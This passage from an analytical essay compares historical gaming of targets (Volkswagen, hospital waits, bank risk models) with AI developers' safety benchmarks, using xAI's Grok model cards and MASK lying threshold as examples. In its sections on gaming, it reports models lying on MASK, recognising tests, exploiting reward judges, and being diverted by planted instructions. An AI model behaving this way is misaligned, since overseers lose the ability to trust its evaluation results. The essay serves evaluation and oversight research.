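| English hospital and ambulance waits | Hospitals and ambulance services | Managers' jobs, public shame | Misreporting, output distortion | Inspections, spot checks, whistle-blowers | Partly | Yes |
| Volkswagen diesels | Testing laboratories | Permission to sell the cars | Software that recognised the test | Road tests by a university | From 2014 | Little sign of any |
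| European fuel consumption | Laboratories that car makers paid | Fines and taxes | Preparing cars for the test | Fuel-card records | Yes | About a third of the reported gain |
| Banks' risk estimates | Banks | Capital they had to hold | Understating risk | Loan records and trading losses | Yes | None found |
| AI leaderboards | An outside website, from versions that developers chose | Publicity and customers | Submitting many versions or a special one | Outside researchers, a company's fine print | Partly | Yes |
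| AI developers' safety reports | Developers | Reputation, freedom to release models | Some selective reporting, intent unclear | Outside reviewers | Rarely | Unknown |

### What the table supports

The way people game a number seems to depend on who holds the data. Factories, police forces, hospitals and banks supplied their own figures, and the usual problem was that those figures were misleading. Schools and car makers faced tests designed by outsiders, and they mostly prepared for the test. AI developers are in both positions, so they will probably train for public benchmarks and report their own results selectively.

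Outside researchers and whistleblowers exposed much of the gaming, while the bodies that relied on the figures seldom did. The main exception is the English health inspectorate, which found the altered ambulance times while it was responsible for the star ratings.

Most of the cases involved real improvement as well as gaming, but the real share of the reported gain varied widely. Most of the gain was real in New York's murder figures and in ambulance response times, which count actual events. Less than half was real in several of the school comparisons and in European fuel consumption, where the figures came from artificial tests. English emergency departments are an exception, because their figures also count actual events but patients reported only about two fifths of the official improvement. The pattern is weak with so few cases, but it suggests caution about AI safety benchmarks, which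 are also artificial tests.

The table can't show how often institutions game their targets, because it contains only cases that somebody caught and thought worth studying. If institutions gamed 40 of 100 targets, and researchers studied half of those 40 but only a tenth of the other 60, the researchers would find gaming in 20 of the 26 targets they studied, or 77 per cent. Undiscovered gaming has the opposite effect, making gaming look rarer than it is. The table also has no case in which a government raised the stakes and researchers looked hard but found no gaming. Kelman and Friedman's study of emergency departments comes closest, but other researchers dispute it.

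### Results just inside the threshold

If safety indicators come to matter more, developers' results should cluster just on the passing side of any numerical threshold. Few companies have published a threshold precise enough to test this, but Elon Musk's company xAI has. In August 2025 it said it would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions (xAI, 2025). The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would help it, asks separately what it believes, and counts its answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

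The table gives results from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The last two columns show how often the model went along with openly malicious tasks and how often an attacker's planted instructions diverted it from its work. The 2025 framework set no threshold for either rate.

| Model | Lied on MASK | Went along with malicious tasks | Diverted by planted instructions |
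|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly, November 2025 | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first, November 2025 | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 30% | 33% |

A result of 49 per cent is just below the threshold of 50. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of such situations, the margin of error runs from about 46 to 52 per cent, so the test could not establish that the model was below the threshold. The threshold and Grok 4's score have the same date, so xAI probably knew that its current model would pass. But the result of 27 per cent is well below the threshold, which is evidence against crowding, and four results from one company are too few to settle the question. Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2, against a threshold of 2, is also close to the limit, but it is a single case.

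A fair test would collect results from many developers, including results for models that failed and were never released. If ten of these results fell close to a threshold, and each was equally likely to land on either side, nine or more would pass only about 1 per cent of the time. A roughly even split would count strongly against the prediction. But crowding on the passing side would not prove gaming, since a developer may honestly keep improving a model until it passes, much as doctors in English emergency departments saw patients sooner.

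### Published scores and unannounced tests

Models' scores will probably improve faster on tests that developers expect than on tests that outsiders give without warning. The school and fuel figures suggest that less than half of a steep rise on the expected tests would carry over to the unannounced ones.

An independent tester could check this by writing new questions of the same kind and giving them to both the old and new models. Suppose a developer reports that harmful answers fell from 20 to 5 per cent between two models, and the tester finds a fall from 24 to 18 per cent. The tester's 6-point improvement is 40 per cent of the 15 points the developer published. If that share stayed close to 100 per cent for several developers over several releases, the prediction would be wrong.

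Nobody has yet published such a series for safety. The gap between the two versions of Llama 4 was in how much website visitors liked their answers, so it is only indirect evidence.

### Risks without a threshold

The cases predict that developers will neglect risks that no important indicator covers. Between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI's models improved on the measure that had a threshold in 2025 and got much worse on two that did not, which is the pattern output distortion would produce.

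The results may also have an innocent explanation. xAI thought Grok 4.20 might be more honest because it followed instructions better, and reported that following system prompts (a customer's standing instructions) more closely also made it easier to misuse. The same change could have moved the results in opposite directions. Test conditions may have differed too. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, fell from 19 per cent in the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 to 4 per cent in Grok 4.20, even though it had no threshold.

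Developers can also set a threshold on the wrong metric. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, a company could meet its MASK threshold without reducing the main danger.

The prediction would be wrong if results on other measures kept improving at their earlier pace after a developer adopted a threshold. For risks with no published results, an auditor could compare the staff and computing power the company devoted to them before and after. Better results on the targeted risk would not refute the prediction, because it concerns neglect of other risks.

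### Tests and categories that change

Developers under pressure are likely to redefine tests and categories in their own favour. The 27 per cent for Grok 4.20 comes from what xAI calls a modified version of MASK. The model card compares that result with 43 per cent for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. Running Grok 4 on the modified version would show how much of the improvement came from the change of test.

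xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists the test as "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to the MASK results five days after the card's date. Public benchmarks contain mistakes, so none of this need be gaming. Correcting a published result is what an honest company should do.

Vague definitions leave room for the same thing without any revision. xAI also promised that its models would answer less than 5 per cent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests, but 20 per cent when the request included an attack on the filter. The framework did not specify whether such attacks counted. The model might still have refused some of the requests that the filter missed.

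This prediction is wrong if developers tighten their definitions as often as they loosen them and the changes do not cluster shortly before releases. One piece of evidence already counts against the prediction. Anthropic adopted a new threshold for automated research and announced within months that it had met the threshold.

### The most candid developer

The developer that reports its problems most fully is likely to look worst, as the police force with honest records did. In November 2025 xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal tests had used only the English prompts, although it had described a test in six languages. When tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent of harmful requests, while xAI had reported zero for Grok 4. xAI warned readers not to compare the two figures, but anyone who did would have concluded that the new model was worse.

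Publishing nothing avoids that comparison, but the omission can attract attention. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out the missing report a month before xAI published one.

This prediction applies better to incident counts and raw scores than to grades. The Future of Life Institute gave its highest grades to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both disclose a lot, so a grade that rewards disclosure may offset the penalty for disclosing. To test the prediction, an outsider would have to measure every developer's incident rate in the same way. If the companies that reported the most incidents also had the highest rates, they would look worst because their incidents were more frequent, not because they disclosed more.

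### Reasons to expect more gaming

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI is unusually vulnerable because it can adapt to a test with almost no intermediate steps. A headteacher who wants higher scores has to understand the test, work out a plan and persuade the staff to follow it. Training automatically changes a model in whatever direction earns more reward, without anyone needing to understand how the new behaviour satisfies the test.

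A careful developer keeps test questions out of training, so it goes too far to say that benchmarks become direct inputs to a model's reward. But the method of grading the answers can still enter training. xAI uses a language model to judge how undesirable Grok's behaviour is during training, and lowers the reward accordingly. It also uses a language model to grade refusals in its published tests. If two such judges make the same errors, training can teach a model to exploit them, and the published score will improve.

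The harm from optimizing for a score depends partly on how large the score's errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies a result like Majka and El-Mhamdi's to AI training, but nobody knows whether the errors in a given safety benchmark are small enough for further optimization to stay useful.

Models may also recognise a test without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. In xAI's alignment audit, Grok 4.20 produced remarks that it might be in a test at a rate of 9 per cent, and the company noted that the model could have detected tests more often without its output showing it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a sufficiently capable system could degrade the evaluation itself faster than people can improve it. That would differ from the older cases, because schools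 can coach pupils for a test, but its writers do not have to deal with pupils cleverer than they are.

Rivalry adds to the pressure, as it did among car makers. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and each may also believe the world will be safer if it wins.

The greatest difference between these cases and AI is that an indicator of catastrophic risk can't be checked against outcomes if no catastrophe has happened. A bank's estimate of trading losses can be checked against actual losses every working day. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of five years without one is 99.5 per cent if the developer is right and 95.1 per cent if it is wrong, so five years without a catastrophe give outsiders almost no evidence about which figure is correct. Smaller incidents can help, but only if they have the same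 causes as a catastrophe would.

### Reasons to expect less

There are far fewer AI developers to audit than hospitals or schools. England's star ratings covered about 600 organisations, while the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies. Investigating eight companies twice a year as thoroughly as METR investigated Anthropic would take about ten people working full time. Recruiting people with the right skills and no ties to the companies might be harder than paying them.

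Many employees of AI companies want their models to be safe. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work best where people widely agree that performance has to improve, because a target can give staff a shared mission. Such employees are also a source of information. Bevan and Hood cite research finding that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely completed a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. But people who share the overseers' aims can still game a target when they have a reason to, as employees who own company stock do.

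A model is easier to retest than a school or a hospital. A tester can put the same question to identical copies a thousand times, vary one word, and repeat the experiment a year later. This isn't possible with pupils, who remember the test and change as they grow up. Testers lose this advantage if the company deletes the old model or refuses access to it.

Finally, the cost of a scandal is a good deterrent only if someone is likely to check for gaming. Volkswagen's scandal was very expensive, but the prospect of one did not deter its engineers for almost ten years, presumably because they did not expect anyone to find out.

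The older cases seem a reasonable guide to benchmark scores and company reports, where the ways of gaming are familiar and checking is easier in practice than usual. They are a poor guide to estimates of catastrophic risk, which have no record of outcomes comparable to the defaults that the banks' critics could eventually count.

### Whether to attach rewards to numbers

In an article adapted from the book *The Tyranny of Metrics*, the historian Jerry Z. Muller (2018) objects to "metric fixation", the belief that standardised numbers can replace experienced judgment and that rewards tied to them are the best way to motivate people. Muller accepts measurement as a tool for diagnosis, for instance when a police department uses crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars, but objects when managers use the same reports to decide promotions.

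Muller also describes harms that occur even when nobody cheats. Collecting the figures takes time away from the work, and people avoid experiments that may fail. In another essay, Muller points out that the analysts who located Osama bin Laden worked for years with no measurable result. Research on AI safety could look just as unproductive for a long time.

Undark's *Measure for Measure* (2018), a review of Muller's book, criticizes it for relying too heavily on anecdotes and finds its closing checklist on how to use metrics more valuable. The criticism is fair, but the distinction between using metrics for diagnosis and using them for reward is supported by more than anecdotes. The national tests that exposed Texas's inflated scores were informative largely because nobody's job depended on them.

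A second review, Cato Institute's *The Tyranny of Metrics*, makes a stronger objection. A barber's customers can judge a haircut for themselves, so profit measures a barber's work fairly well. Taxpayers cannot judge public services that way and must pay for them regardless, so they need numbers and openness. The review concludes that governments need more measurement and private firms can be left alone. But an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and profit does not measure that risk. The argument for measuring public services therefore seems to apply to AI safety too, even though the developers are private.

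Defenders of targets also have evidence that removing them does harm. Wales stopped publishing secondary school league tables in 2001, while England continued. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* reports that Welsh pupils then fell behind by an average of almost two grades per pupil in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16. The weakest schools lost most, and the researchers found that gaming by English schools did not explain the difference. They concluded that publishing better information is not enough without some outside incentive. The evidence would be more secure if it came from a test that carried no rewards for schools, because GCSE results also determined a school's place in the English tables.

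According to the same summary, the targets led English hospitals to concentrate each year on patients who might breach that year's limit or the next, which disadvantaged people who had waited much less time.

In *Covid-hit public services could be further disrupted by government targets*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, says it thinks well-planned targets can improve services and advises ministers to develop them with the people who will have to meet them. In later advice, the institute (2024) tells ministers to amend or drop targets that have perverse effects.

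Muller's argument seems right about how managers should treat their own researchers. It is weaker as advice to outsiders, because they would have to rely largely on the experienced judgment of the developers they are trying to check. Outsiders could still use indicators mainly to decide where to investigate, and base penalties on what the investigation finds.

### Several measures with expiry dates

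Gasser and colleagues want to keep measuring but assume that every measure will decay. They propose publishing several measures that constrain one another, instead of a single combined score that hides the trade-offs. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each measure still tracks what it should, and evaluators with different interests would guard against capture. Every major evaluation framework would expire on a set date unless somebody showed that it still worked.

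Four warning signs of a decaying benchmark have been proposed: models suddenly master it, differences between the best models shrink, scores rise while real-world results do not, and test material leaks into training. Three of the four refusal tests in HELM Safety already have average pass rates above 90 per cent. The tests may have decayed, or most models may have learned to refuse, and a fresh test could help tell which.

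Metrics are less certain to decay than Gasser and colleagues suggest. Deaths and insurance claims remained good checks on New York's crime figures for nearly two decades. Using several measures also offers little protection against gaming if one or two dominate, as waiting times did in the star ratings.

The proposal does not address one drawback of expiry dates, which is that results from a new test cannot be compared with earlier ones. A regulator could avoid this by letting the reward expire but still giving the old test to a sample of models.

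### Which remedies have evidence

The older institutions tried some of the proposed remedies, with mixed results.

| Remedy | Evidence from the older cases | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A second measure with no reward | Strong for detection: school tests, household crime survey, fuel cards | Outside tests exist, but few match a published safety score |
| Inspecting original records | Strong for detection; English crime recording later improved | METR's reviews, with voluntary access |
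| Tests that vary | Encouraging: newer diesel cars emit far less on the road since Europe added a road test | Random testing works in simulations |
| A limit on the benefit of a firm's own estimates | Too recent to judge in banking | Untried |
| Credit for progress instead of a pass mark | No result in these cases | Untried |
| Stricter targets announced years ahead | Waits fell in England, alongside other changes | Untried |
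| Removing the reward | Mixed: national school tests stayed informative, Welsh results fell behind | Some benchmarks carry no formal reward |
| Expiry dates and regular review | No direct trial | Untried as a rule |

England once tried giving schools credit for pupils' progress. Its Progress 8 measure compares pupils' results in eight subjects with those of others who started at the same level, so a school gains from improving any pupil's results. The former education minister David Laws told the Institute for Government that the measure was a response to problems with earlier targets. An equivalent for AI would reward a developer for each reduction in harmful behaviour, so the developer would have no reason to stop just inside a threshold. But it would also remove the clear line at which a developer has to act, which makes it unsuitable for the most dangerous abilities.

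Announcing targets in advance addresses the ratchet effect. As Propper and colleagues describe, the English government decided in 2000 to reduce the longest permitted wait from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005, so a hospital's good performance one year did not make its target harder the next. AI changes so quickly that a five-year schedule would probably be obsolete within a year, but a schedule tied to levels of AI ability might work.

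Bevan and Hood offer speed cameras as an example of how to make tests unpredictable. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed sets them off. An AI evaluator could likewise publish its procedure beforehand, keep the timing and content of each test secret, and publish the questions afterwards.

Outsiders usually lack the access needed to inspect original records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as independent verification that draws on "deep, secure access to non-public information". With an intermediate level of access, auditors could sample internal logs and read a model's written reasoning without the developer handing over the model. That would be enough to check many claims about incidents and monitoring, but not to look for abilities that the developer had trained the model to hide.

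Inspections also have to continue. English police forces improved their crime recording over several rounds of inspection, but the Wiltshire ambulance service was altering response times again within three years of being exposed.
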